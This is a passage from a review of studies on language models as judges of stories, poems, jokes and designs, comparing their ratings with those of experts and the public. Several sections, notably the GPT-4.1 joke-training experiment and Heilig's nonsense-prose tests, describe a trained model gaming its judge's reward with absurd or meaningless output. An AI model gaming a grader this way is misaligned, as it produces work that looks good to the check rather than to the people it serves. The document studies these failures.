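| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models | Correct guesses about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graduate students | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Members of the public | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
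| Three language models | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The students preferred the human stories by 1.25 points. The public preferred the AI stories by nearly as much, and the judges preferred them by 1.85 points. The paper also reports the spread of the ratings, so we can calculate how these gaps affect correlations. If half the stories were human, and the judges' scores were unrelated to anyone else's ratings among stories from the same source, the judges would still correlate at about 0.50 with the public and −0.55 with the students across all the stories. Even if the judges agreed perfectly with the students about which human stories are better and which AI stories are better, their overall correlation with the students would be about −0.12.

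A correlation across stories from different sources can therefore reflect mainly which source each group prefers. Ismayilzada and colleagues don't report correlations within each source, so we can't tell whether the students, the public and the judges would pick the same story from a hundred written by one model.

The researchers tried to explain the split by predicting each group's ratings from measurable features of the stories. The students gave higher ratings to stories whose meaning differed from others written around the same three words. The public and the judges rated those stories lower and preferred stories that used more distinct words, though such stories tend to be longer. But the AI stories were longer and more alike than the human ones, and the analysis didn't account for who wrote each story. The features may therefore only identify the AI stories, without explaining why people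 liked them.

The groups also differed in how much they read. Each student read all 431 stories, while the average member of the public read about 14. For example, the phrase "in the heart of the" occurs 33 times in the AI stories. A reader who sees it once may find it atmospheric, but will recognize it as a formula after reading hundreds of these stories. Members of the public might have agreed with the students if they had read as many.

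Another possibility is that the students marked a story down when they thought a machine had written it, since they could nearly always tell. But the public could usually tell too, and still gave the AI stories higher ratings. Oddly, when the researchers asked these readers how they told the stories apart, they described AI stories as wordy, formulaic and hard to read, and human stories as more enjoyable. Perhaps they took elaborate writing for creativity without liking it much, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also rated the AI stories as more effective.

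### Judges' preference for AI stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used much stronger writing models. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 stories each, and another 100 came from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. On a website, 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated stories blind from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. This gave 441 sets of ratings, about 2.2 per story. The only model used as a judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model older than any of the five that wrote stories.

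On the human stories, Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and the readers' ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration was the only criterion above 0.30. On the AI stories, the judge gave every story full marks on six of the criteria, so no correlation could be calculated for those six.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI stories. The evidence for this is good on some criteria, such as novelty, where the judge scored the AI stories 0.70 points above the human ones and the readers put them only 0.15 points ahead. For overall creativity, however, the judge put the AI stories 0.10 points ahead and the readers put them 0.11 ahead. The readers gave the AI stories slightly higher averages on every criterion except surprise, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. The judge's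 more basic fault was giving almost everything a 5. Even the human stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, which left little room for a larger gap. These scores could hardly be used in a search to distinguish one AI story from another.

The paper describes the bias as self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. If the judge has a bias, it is towards machine prose in general, so using a judge and a writer from different companies wouldn't remove it.

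The human ratings also have problems. About 91 percent of the raters were native speakers of Italian, and those who chose to read in Italian saw the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. These readers were comparing AI prose with an AI translation of human prose, which may be one reason they found so little difference. The paper also doesn't report how closely the raters agreed with each other, so it is hard to say how high the correlations could have been.

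Newer models don't always agree with human raters better than older ones do. In *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared two models with four human raters on 997 short stories written by people. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.40, and those of the much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.16. Both models rated their own stories higher than the human stories, and GPT-3.5 gave none of its own less than 3 out of 5. No person rated the AI stories, so the study doesn't show whether the models' preference is a mistake. Readers might share it, since the British public in the previous study also preferred AI stories.

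Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly favored human writing in a different test. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, had it score 150 narratives by people, such as film synopses, and 150 by language models. They labeled all the human narratives creative and all the AI ones uncreative, because an earlier study had found AI narratives less varied and worse paced. They treated a narrative as judged creative if Claude gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three of the human narratives and none of the AI ones met this standard.

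The result of three out of 150 mostly reflects a strict cutoff. The judge's average score was 2.69 for human narratives and 2.02 for AI ones. If the scores are roughly normal, a human narrative would outscore an AI one about 76 percent of the time, and a cutoff of 2.35 would sort about 70 percent of the narratives correctly. Graduate students who spot-checked pairs from this and two other datasets agreed with the labels 73 percent of the time. Inconsistent scoring harms a search, though harsh scoring does not, and Lu and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of the same item were consistent across three runs in only 40 percent of cases.

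The labels also depend entirely on who wrote each narrative. A judge could get every label right by recognizing machine prose and still be unable to tell which of two AI narratives is more creative.

### A Persian judge chosen by two raters

In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) chose a language model as judge by how well its scores agreed with human ratings. Two raters scored 100 short literary texts by Persian speakers and 100 by GPT-3.5, on themes such as love, longing and despair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the raters' average scores better than GPT-4o did, so the researchers used Claude to score texts by six language models.

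Claude's advantage came almost entirely from the human texts. On those, its intraclass correlation with the raters averaged 0.52 across four criteria, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o, whose correlation on fluency was −0.26. On AI texts, the kind Claude was used to score, the two models were practically tied, with averages of 0.56 for Claude and 0.54 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o was ahead on originality and flexibility. GPT-4o also tended to rate AI texts above human ones, which counted against it but would matter little when comparing AI texts with each other.

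Tourajmehr and colleagues say in their limitations section that they designed the questions and did the scoring themselves, so the selection favored the judge that best matched their own taste.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, later had five graduate students rate 200 texts from the same collection, again half by humans and half by GPT-3.5, on a scale from 1 to 3. They compared the students' average ratings with the scores of seven judges. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation for the seven judges. Its last column, calculated from the published reliability of the students' ratings, estimates how well a sixth student would have matched the other five.

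| Criterion | Judges, human texts | Judges, AI texts | Expected for a sixth student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The students agreed with each other far less than the two researchers had. The reliability of their averaged originality ratings was 0.40, which implies a correlation of about 0.12 between individual students. The researchers' intraclass correlation on originality had been 0.67 for human texts and 0.70 for AI texts. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions and the scale had changed, but people who design a test together can be expected to apply it similarly.

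Modarres and colleagues conclude that the judges have limited alignment with people, especially on subjective qualities. Compared with a sixth student, the judges do rather well on originality and about as well on fluency and elaboration. They do worse on attractiveness and on the emotion in AI texts. On overall creativity, they are slightly above the student's level for human texts and slightly below it for AI texts, the kind that a search has to rank. The estimates for the student are probably a little low, because the published reliability also treats consistent differences in harshness between students as disagreement. Showing a judge examples of human scores, taking a vote among several judges, or having them debate did not consistently improve the results.

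### Editors and ordinary readers of poetry

A 2015 study by Lamb and colleagues found that experts and ordinary readers disagree about the quality of poems. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) reused the study's 90 poems. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, 30 from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and 30 from a beginners' web forum, where they had received no positive feedback. The place of publication serves as the expert ranking. In the 2015 study, non-experts' quality ratings correlated with this ranking at −0.33, meaning they tended to put the beginners' poems first and the poems from *Poetry* last. Novelty was the only one of nine criteria on which they agreed with the editors, with a correlation of 0.38.

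The judges matched the editors much better. When GPT-4o was given one poem at a time to assign to one of the three groups, its answers correlated with the true groups at 0.62, and those of Claude 3 Opus at 0.57. Ranking poems against each other worked better, probably because it kept the models from rating most poems as average. When Claude ranked sets of 15 by quality, its combined results correlated with the true groups at 0.87, but the correlation fell to 0.57 when all 90 poems were in one prompt.

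Sawicki and colleagues conclude that language models can surpass non-experts at evaluating poetry, because the models better predicted where a poem had been published. Place of publication correlated at 0.87 with Claude's ranking and at −0.33 with the non-experts' ratings. If the ranking and the ratings are related only through place of publication, the correlation between them would be 0.87 × −0.33, or about −0.29. A researcher who took ordinary readers as the standard would then have rejected Claude as a judge.

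The 0.87 would probably be lower among poems of similar standing because of range restriction. The collection doesn't rank the poems within each group, so it can't show whether Claude could find the best of the 30 poems from *Poetry*. The models' training data may also have included some of the poems, perhaps next to the magazine's name. The collection dates from 2015, so it contains no poems by modern language models.

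Ordinary readers can prefer AI poems to those of famous poets. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed non-experts poems by well-known poets and ChatGPT's imitations of them. Participants correctly guessed whether a poem was by a human or AI 46.6 percent of the time. This is slightly below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, and with 16,340 guesses the difference is too large to be chance. They judged AI poems to be human-written more often than they did the human poems. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

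Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems are easier to understand, and that readers mistake the complexity of human poems for a machine's incoherence. Porter told *New Scientist*, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks the expected rhyme scheme on purpose, while ChatGPT's poems in her style never did. No language model rated the poems in this study, but one that rewarded plain meaning and regular rhyme might well have agreed with these readers. A search guided by its ratings would have produced more and more plain, regularly rhymed poems.

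### Telling readers who wrote a poem

Porter and Machery's second experiment also tested how readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem affect their ratings. According to Nature Asia's summary, the researchers randomly divided 696 participants into three groups. One was told that the poems were written by people, another that they were written by AI, and the third was told nothing about authorship. Participants who were told the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities than those who were told they were by people, regardless of who had actually written them. The group told nothing about authorship preferred the AI poems.

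Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the difference must come from the labels. A study that tells readers which poems AI wrote will therefore make AI elites look worse against human poems than a blind study would. Comparing elites with typical outputs of the same model is probably less biased, since both carry the same label, though nobody in these studies checked. Ratings from readers who know AI wrote a poem are sometimes more useful than blind ones. If a magazine plans to print the poem with a note that AI wrote it, those ratings better predict how its readers will respond.

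Readers can still guess who wrote a story when the label is removed. The two psychology students identified the author correctly 94 percent of the time, so the study was barely blind for them. A study with experts should ask them to guess the author, as this one did, and then check whether their ratings correlate with their guesses.

Most of the judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested reacted to a false revision history. Judges might react to a byline too, but that experiment didn't vary the author. Hiding the author wouldn't make a judge neutral, because Llama gave AI stories higher scores without knowing who had written them.

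### Korean poems ranked blind

Specialists may recognize AI poems by fairly superficial features. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* reports a blind ranking of 40 sets of three poems. Each set had a human poem, a "baseline" poem by GPT-5.2, and a "refined" poem that GPT-5.2 wrote with extra advice about form. The advice was to vary the line lengths and line endings, use fewer connective endings, match the length of a human poem and allow some nonstandard spacing. The study's five literature students ranked each set by how human the poems sounded. First place earned two points and second place one, so each kind of poem could get at most 80 points from each student.

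| Kind of poem | Average points per student | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.2 | 33% |
| Refined | 45.0 | 56% |
| Human | 48.8 | 61% |

The advice closed about five-sixths of the gap between the baseline and the human poems. The remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, although 40 sets are too few to rule out a real one. All five students gave the baseline poems the fewest points, though they often disagreed about individual sets. One student gave the refined poems more points than the human ones.

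This evidence is about naturalness, not quality, since a dull poem can still sound human. But it suggests that specialists' low opinion of AI writing may not be permanent. If they are reacting to uniform line lengths and repeated endings, a better prompt may change their opinion, and a judge calibrated on their old ratings would be out of date.

### Experts or the intended audience?

*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) is a response to Porter and Machery. On this view, a survey of people who seldom read poetry measures what they happen to like, and a model that judges poems should learn from people who know the field. The consensual assessment technique rests on the same idea. Experts also tend to agree with each other more. The two psychology students had intraclass correlations between 0.62 and 0.90, and the public between 0.43 and 0.71. Another reason to prefer experts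 in a search is that if ordinary readers reward length or familiar phrasing, a program can supply those without limit.

Agreement among raters is limited evidence that they judge well, because people with the same training may share prejudices as well as insights. The two Persian researchers also agreed well, but the students who later rated texts from the same collection hardly agreed at all. These studies also use "expert" loosely, to cover professional writers, students of literature, psychology students who write, and editors whose only recorded opinion is that they accepted a poem. These groups may not agree with each other, and none of the studies compares them on the same works.

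The opposite position is that a work succeeds if it pleases the people it is for. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) says that pointing out people's poor taste does little to reduce the importance of Porter and Machery's result. Someone evolving verses for greeting cards has no reason to care what the editors of *Poetry* would accept, so a judge that agrees with those editors but not with card buyers is a bad judge for that purpose.

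Much of this dispute depends on whether ordinary readers would keep their preferences after reading more. If they came to find AI stories repetitive after reading a hundred, the experts' ratings would predict ordinary readers' later opinions, and the two standards would largely agree. If their preferences didn't change, researchers would have to choose a standard based on what the works are for. Researchers could test this by giving members of the public as many stories as the psychology students read and tracking their ratings over time.

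Until then, researchers should at least keep the groups' ratings separate. Weighting the students and the public equally in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues would give human and AI stories the same average, about 3.0. Readers would seem to have no preference, although the two groups have opposite preferences of more than a point each. The panel in the study by Tutone and colleagues, which ranged from professors to laypeople, also rated the two sources nearly equal for creativity, and its average could be hiding a similar split.

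## Nonsense prose and jokes that judges rate highly

A judge's blind spot can go unnoticed until a search produces a text that exploits it. Researchers can look for blind spots earlier by writing texts that any judge should reject and checking their scores. They can also train a model to maximize the judge's score and then read what it writes. Either test needs only one bad text with a high score to show that a judge can fail.

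### Heilig's three sentences

In August 2025, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how language models rate nonsense prose, and by March 2026 he had run a similar test on newer models. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes the later test. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking along a street in the rain and noticing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void".

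The models consistently rated the nonsense higher. This was true from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, even with reasoning switched on. Heilig repeated the tests many times, so a few odd ratings are unlikely to explain the result. But AFP doesn't report the scores or the number of trials, and a rise from 5 to 6 would matter much less than a rise from 2 to 9. It also doesn't mention any human ratings of the same sentences.

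The original text is coherent but dull, while the last version is ornate and incoherent, so comparing them can't separate the effect of style from the effect of coherence. A fuller test would also include an ornate text that makes sense and a plain one that doesn't. Here are some invented scores for such a test.

| Wording | Makes sense | Doesn't make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 2 |
| Ornate | 8 | 7 |

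This judge takes off one point for incoherence but adds five for ornate wording, so it scores the nonsense four points above the original. In a search where every candidate was ornate, it would still keep the one that made sense. A judge with the two scores in the bottom row swapped would keep the nonsense. Both judges would score the nonsense far above the original, so that comparison can't show whether a judge rewards only ornate wording or also rewards incoherence.

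### Whether people would do the same

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who took no part in the research, told AFP that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgment. He said he wasn't sure people were very different, since nearly all forms of reasoning have blind spots.

There is some evidence that human judges can rate nonsense prose highly. In May 2026 a human jury gave the Commonwealth Short Story Prize to a story full of similes that a critic, in New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026), thought bore little relation to anything a person might perceive. The critic also suspected that AI had written the story, but this is unproven and doesn't affect the point about the jury. One prize is weak evidence, and the jury may have seen sense where the critic saw none, or liked the story despite its similes.

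People and models share at least one bias about literary style. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) finds that both prefer writing attributed to humans. The bias may be stronger in one group than the other, though, and it doesn't show that either prefers nonsense.

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) note in *LLMs Generate Kitsch* that people often rate works by language models above human ones in controlled studies, yet the same works can seem generic and hollow. In their experiment, readers perceived stories by language models as kitschier than human ones, once the analysis accounted for what each reader meant by "kitsch". Readers may therefore give a text a good overall rating and still notice its faults when asked about them.

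To settle the matter, people would have to rate the same sentences the models rated. A study of nine older language models, described by Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, shows how to do this. People chose the more natural sentence in each of hundreds of pairs, and the researchers checked whether the models ranked the pairs the same way. For Heilig's question, readers would choose the better text in a blind comparison. They should also say whether each text makes sense, because otherwise researchers can't tell readers who enjoy nonsense from readers who assume that a difficult sentence must mean something.

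Such a study could be small. If a judge prefers the nonsense in 80 percent of pairs and readers prefer it in 50 percent, about 40 independent pairs for the judge and 40 for the readers would usually be enough to detect the difference. It should also report results for experienced and occasional readers of literature separately, since the graduate students and the British public in the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues had opposite preferences.

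If readers turned out to prefer the nonsense as strongly as the models do, agreement with people would be a poor standard for this kind of writing. Even then, a model judge would be easier to exploit than a panel of readers, because a program can try thousands of phrases on a model and keep the one that works best, whereas readers would tire. Shevlin warns that processes with little human oversight are open to exploitation, and gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions.

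### What the ratings can't show about GPT-5's training

In August 2025, Heilig also made the larger claim that OpenAI had optimized GPT-5 to write prose that other language models rate highly but that makes less sense to people. His measurements show how GPT models score certain texts, but they don't establish why. The training data may have included a lot of overwritten fiction, or the people who compared answers during training may have favored elaborate ones. In either case, the model might both write such prose and rate it highly, even if no language model had judged its writing during training.

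Heilig also argues that models increasingly judge each other's work during development, so one version could pass the effect on to the next. The effect did persist from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but successive versions presumably share much of their training data, and that alone could preserve it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a case in which a reward changed the prose of the company's models. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to a personality setting called "Nerdy", which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the uses of "goblin". These figures imply that, on average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in any other response.

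To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets checked. During training, the creatures also became more common in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI suggests that the habit may have spread further when later training reused the model's own answers.

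This makes Heilig's explanation more plausible, because a reward can evidently spread a mannerism well beyond its intended setting. But OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model supplied that reward, and mentioning goblins is different from writing nonsense. Testing the claim about GPT-5 would take the same kind of audit, looking for ornate nonsense instead of goblins, and only OpenAI has the training records for that. Outsiders could at least train two copies of a small writing model, one with a language model as judge and one with human choices, and have people read the results.

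### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the Funniest Joke With RL (According to GPT-4.1)* (agg, 2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a test of the second kind. ("RL" is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.) The small model Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, and GPT-4.1 scored them. GRPO, the group method used to train several of the story-writing models, then made the higher-scoring jokes more probable. The author changed the scoring prompt twice.

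1. The first prompt asked only how funny the joke was, from 1 to 5. Qwen soon did little but repeat classic jokes.
2. The second used a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality. Qwen turned to absurdities and learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end. A typical one involving a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality. The best joke of the run had a total score of 20.
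3. The third asked how funny the joke was and told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. No joke got more than 9 out of 10, and two tied for first place.

GPT-4.1 may have been right to rate each classic joke highly, since these jokes became classics because people laughed at them. It scored each joke separately, so it couldn't penalize Qwen for repeating them. Rewarding originality fixed the repetition, but Qwen could then score well with strange jokes, which are easier to write than funny ones.

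Under the third prompt, GPT-4.1 gave high scores to jokes about people being scammed by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell. The author was worried and restarted the training from an earlier version of Qwen. (The story writer trained by Baldo and colleagues similarly ended up putting "galactic" in almost everything.) A few hours after the restart, Qwen produced what the author calls the funniest joke of all time. It starts with a cat and a laser pointer, then moves on to a portal to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union and a message accidentally sent on LinkedIn.

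The post has no systematic human ratings. The author was "not nearly as amused as GPT-4.1" by the winner under the second prompt, and called the absurd, oddly profound style that Qwen had learned garbage. Readers in the comments mostly agreed that GPT-4.1 had poor taste in jokes, but they knew how the jokes had been produced and how GPT-4.1 had rated them, so their opinions were not blind. The jokes are bad enough that a blind panel would probably agree, though it might not find them worse than the jokes Qwen wrote before training. Comparing the two sets would show whether the training did harm.

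### Changing the prompt or the judge

One reader asked Claude to rate the cat joke and got a 6 out of 10. To get a better judgment, the reader then told Claude to expect many jokes, some good and some bad, and to be completely honest. The rating fell to 3, and Claude criticized the joke's random turns. Another reader who tried this got similar criticism but a rating of 7. A rating that ranges from 3 to 7 for the same joke is little help in choosing between jokes. Even a prompt that reliably lowered the cat joke's score would improve a search only if the cat joke then scored below a joke that people find funny.

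One reader tested how judges rank a nonsense joke against a popular one. The reader had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, write a joke with all its humor at the end. The joke describes someone analyzing wheat proteins and yeast, and it ends, "Then I realized I was looking for my family history in my sourdough starter." GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke of all time on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly below. The reader could not make sense of the sourdough joke. This is better evidence that the judges share a blind spot than a high score alone, since many people had voted for the Reddit joke. Still, we have only one person's opinion of the sourdough joke, and the judges may have marked down the Reddit joke because it was familiar.

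Showing the model examples of rated jokes seemed to help. After seeing them, ChatGPT wrote a joke about a therapist who says that talking to yourself is fine "as long as you don't interrupt". The reader who had asked for the joke still didn't find it very funny, but thought it could pass for an existing one. Another option is to learn the reward from people, as Lange (2026) does for cartoon captions and humorous headlines in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*. Readers also proposed averaging the scores of three judges. That would reduce errors peculiar to GPT-4.1, but on the sourdough joke two of the three judges made the same choice and the third nearly did.

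One commenter reversed the goal and rewarded Qwen for being unfunny. Qwen came up with a dog that says, "I'm not a dog person", which the commenter found funnier than the jokes in the post. When a different model, phi-4-reasoning, wrote the jokes, it produced a question about a coffee bean at a prom, followed by a long string of meaningless characters. o4-mini reasonably gave this 10 out of 10 for unfunniness. The text also included an explanation that the joke had a stale punchline and was universally regarded as one of the least funny, although the joke had no punchline. If o4-mini read the explanation, this case resembles the blurbs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* that praised stories without telling them.

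### From one failure to a search that reaches it

Bajohr (2025), in *Surface Reading LLMs*, discusses Fabian Offert and Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal's objection to critics who condemn a whole system because of one or two striking outputs. Offert and Dhaliwal compare this to judging whether a die is fair from a single throw. Bajohr agrees, but adds that reading many outputs does teach a reader something about a system's tendencies. The objection applies to claims about how often something happens. One example is still enough to show that something can happen, as a single throw can show that a die has a seven on one face, and Heilig's sentences are evidence of this kind.

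For a search to keep such a sentence, the writing model first has to produce it. If the model does so with probability *p* per text, the chance of at least one in *N* texts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

StorySpark's search scores about 1,600 fragments per genre. If its writing model produced high-scoring nonsense once in a million fragments, the chance of any appearing in a genre's search would be 0.16 percent. If it did so once in a thousand, the chance would be 80 percent. Heilig wrote his sentences himself, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model produces such nonsense.

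Researchers can estimate *p*, the share of the writing model's texts that are nonsense, by sampling the model, but they need a large sample to rule the problem out. If 1,000 texts contain no nonsense, *p* could still be as high as 0.3 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a search through 1,600 texts would have a 99 percent chance of producing some. To be selected, the nonsense would also have to outscore every rival. Researchers can check whether it does by planting a few nonsense texts among real candidates and seeing whether they survive.

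The formula assumes that every text is written from scratch. A search that builds each text from earlier ones can reach nonsense gradually, and Heilig's series of altered versions is well suited to testing this. Suppose five versions, from plain to meaningless, score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. A search that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score could reach the last version, even if its writing model would never produce that version from scratch. If the scores were 4, 3, 2, 3 and 8, the same search would reject the first step. Scoring every version is therefore more useful than scoring only the first and last.

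The joke experiment comes closer to showing what a search does, because Qwen arrived at the cat joke through training and nobody wrote it to fool GPT-4.1. Qwen also arrived at other absurd jokes under a different prompt. But the experiment used only one writing model and one judge in a handful of runs, and the author restarted one run after disliking its theme. Estimating how often training ends this way would take many uninterrupted runs, with blinded readers rating jokes from the start, middle and end of each.

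Test sentences can also stop working once they are published. After his August experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to label some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. A judge could learn to reject those phrases and still give high scores to new ones made in the same way. Anyone repeating the test should write new phrases and keep them private until the judge has scored them.

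## Designs, images and recipes

A program can detect some faults in a design, such as a toy-brick structure that would fall over or has overlapping parts, but it can't calculate whether the structure is well designed. Researchers therefore use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge quality. They check the models' judgments against people's, but the questions they ask people vary, and include which of two designs is better, which one a person made, and which designs look alike. A model that does well on one of these questions may do badly on another.

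In *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026), GPT-5 judged the aesthetics of graphic designs most accurately, at 73 percent. Models generally did worse when they also had to locate a design's flaws, which a judge must do for a program to revise the design from its feedback. *VisionQ* (2026) had 21 judges compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a named criterion. Their choices depended far more on the images than on the criterion, and reordering the options also changed their answers. A judge's separate scores for composition and originality may therefore reflect much the same opinion of the image.

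### A ranking of nine brick designers

In *BrickBench*, Kulits, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models design LEGO builds from 300 descriptions, such as a pelican riding a bicycle. A vision-language model compared two builds at a time, using four views of each but not the description, and picked the one that better met the design standards of an official LEGO set. It judged each pair in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converted its choices into Elo ratings.

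To check the judge, Kulits and colleagues recruited 102 people online. Each compared 40 pairs of models built from the same description, for 4,080 judgments in all. The people and the judge put 34 of the 36 pairs of designers in the same order, so Kendall's tau is (34 − 2)/36 = 0.89.

This is system-level agreement, and many of the pairs were easy. The judge's design ratings range from 753 for GLM 5.3 Flash to 1299 for GPT-6 Astra, and only six pairs of designers are within 50 points of each other. Someone who ordered the other 30 pairs correctly and guessed at random on those six would get 33 right on average. The result is good evidence that the judge can distinguish a strong designer from a weak one, but it doesn't establish whether the judge can pick the best of a hundred designs by the same designer, as a search would require.

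The judge was also more decisive than the people, and Kulits and colleagues rescaled the ratings to compare them. A group of people with different tastes will split its votes more evenly than a single judge that applies the same preference every time. The judge's ratings imply that it would prefer Astra's model to GLM's about 96 percent of the time. If people's ratings were half as spread out (an invented figure), people would prefer Astra's model 83 percent of the time. The order of the designers would be the same, but the judge's 96 percent would overstate how many people agree.

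The designers Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the human study. The judge rates their designs at 1287 and 1286, just below Astra's. Kulits and colleagues point out that these ratings fall within the range they had validated. But Astra was the only designer above 1108 whose designs people had compared, so nobody has checked the judge's ordering of the top three.

Another experiment shows why a search would need more than the judge. When Kulits and colleagues took away the tools for checking a design, fewer than 1 percent of the brick models GPT-5.6 Luna designed were physically valid, and they averaged 156 pairs of overlapping parts each. Yet Luna's overall rating, which combines design with fit to the description, rose by 62 points. A search guided only by this judge could fill up with attractive models that nobody could build. The physics simulator would reject them, but it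 doesn't test how firmly the bricks hold together, so some models that pass might still fall apart.

### Spotting the human design

In a separate test, five people familiar with LEGO design saw a machine-designed model next to a human-designed one and tried to pick the human's. They were right in 323 of 360 trials, or 90 percent. They erred most often on Astra's designs, in 4 of 21 trials.

Kulits and colleagues interpret this as a measure of design quality, and they describe the machine designs as weaker in proportion, surface detail and use of parts. But people can recognize a human design without preferring it. In the study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, members of the public could usually tell which stories were by AI and still rated them higher. The brick models in each pair also matched only in their number of parts, so they usually showed different subjects, and the choice of subject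 may sometimes have revealed which one a person had designed. A blind comparison of human and machine models of the same subject would show whether people prefer the human ones, and could also show whether the judge scores them higher.

Chen and colleagues had their judge score human work as well as generated images. They wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning posters, packaging and other designs, and had six image generators respond to them. Five of the generators had lower average scores than the award winners. The sixth, ArtArk, scored higher than the award winners overall on both sets of briefs, but all six generators scored lower for creative originality.

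Juries had already picked the award winners, so the comparison is with work near the top of the human range. ArtArk's images may be better, or the judge may reward polish more than the juries did. The comparison also put some award winners at a disadvantage, because the judge was given only the first image from each winner's official page. That image might be a detail or a film still, whereas the generators made a single image to answer the brief. The benchmark's code is published under ArtArk's name.

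### Which interface designs repeat each other

In *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers each compared two pairs of interface designs in 100 cases and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. Their combined answers favored one pair in 80 cases. Grok 4.6, the best single judge, chose the same pair in 88.5 percent of the 78 cases where it made a choice.

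Grok's agreement rate is higher than the 85 percent between two reviewers, but Grok was compared with the reviewers' combined answer, which is easier to match than a single reviewer's. If the reviewers are equally good and make independent mistakes, each is right about 92 percent of the time, and a fourth reviewer would match the majority of the other three about 90 percent of the time. Grok is therefore roughly as good as a fourth reviewer.

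Rusia and colleagues still decided not to use Grok for their benchmark. They edited some designs in three steps, either towards a reference design or away from the original, so that similarity should rise or fall at every step. Grok's similarity scores moved correctly in 15 of the 18 series and stalled or reversed in the other three. A score based on image embeddings moved correctly in all 18, although it matched the reviewers in only 82.5 percent of cases. The researchers chose that score using the same 18 series and the same reviewers' answers, so both results somewhat overstate its accuracy. On a separate set of 100 pairs, it separated distinct designs from repetitive ones well, with 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

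Grok's two results also come from different tasks, since it chose between pairs in the comparison with people but gave numerical scores to the edited designs. A judge can be reliable in one format and less so in the other. The edited series need no human ratings, so anyone planning a search could run a similar check on quality by damaging a good design in stages and seeing whether the judge's score falls each time.

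A search such as MAP-Elites could use a similarity judge to check whether two designs are really different, but not to decide which is better. Rusia and colleagues define a model's originality as how much its designs differ from other models' designs for the same brief. Seed 1.6 Flash had the highest originality of the 33 models, 0.81, above the 0.76 for human designers. It also met the fewest of the briefs' requirements, 74 percent, compared with 98 percent for the human designs. A search that selected only for originality would favor designs like Seed 1.6 Flash's.

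### When a judge counts as equivalent to an expert

Researchers who want to replace a design expert with a judge sometimes argue that the two don't differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because a small study will rarely find a significant difference even when there is a large one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof:

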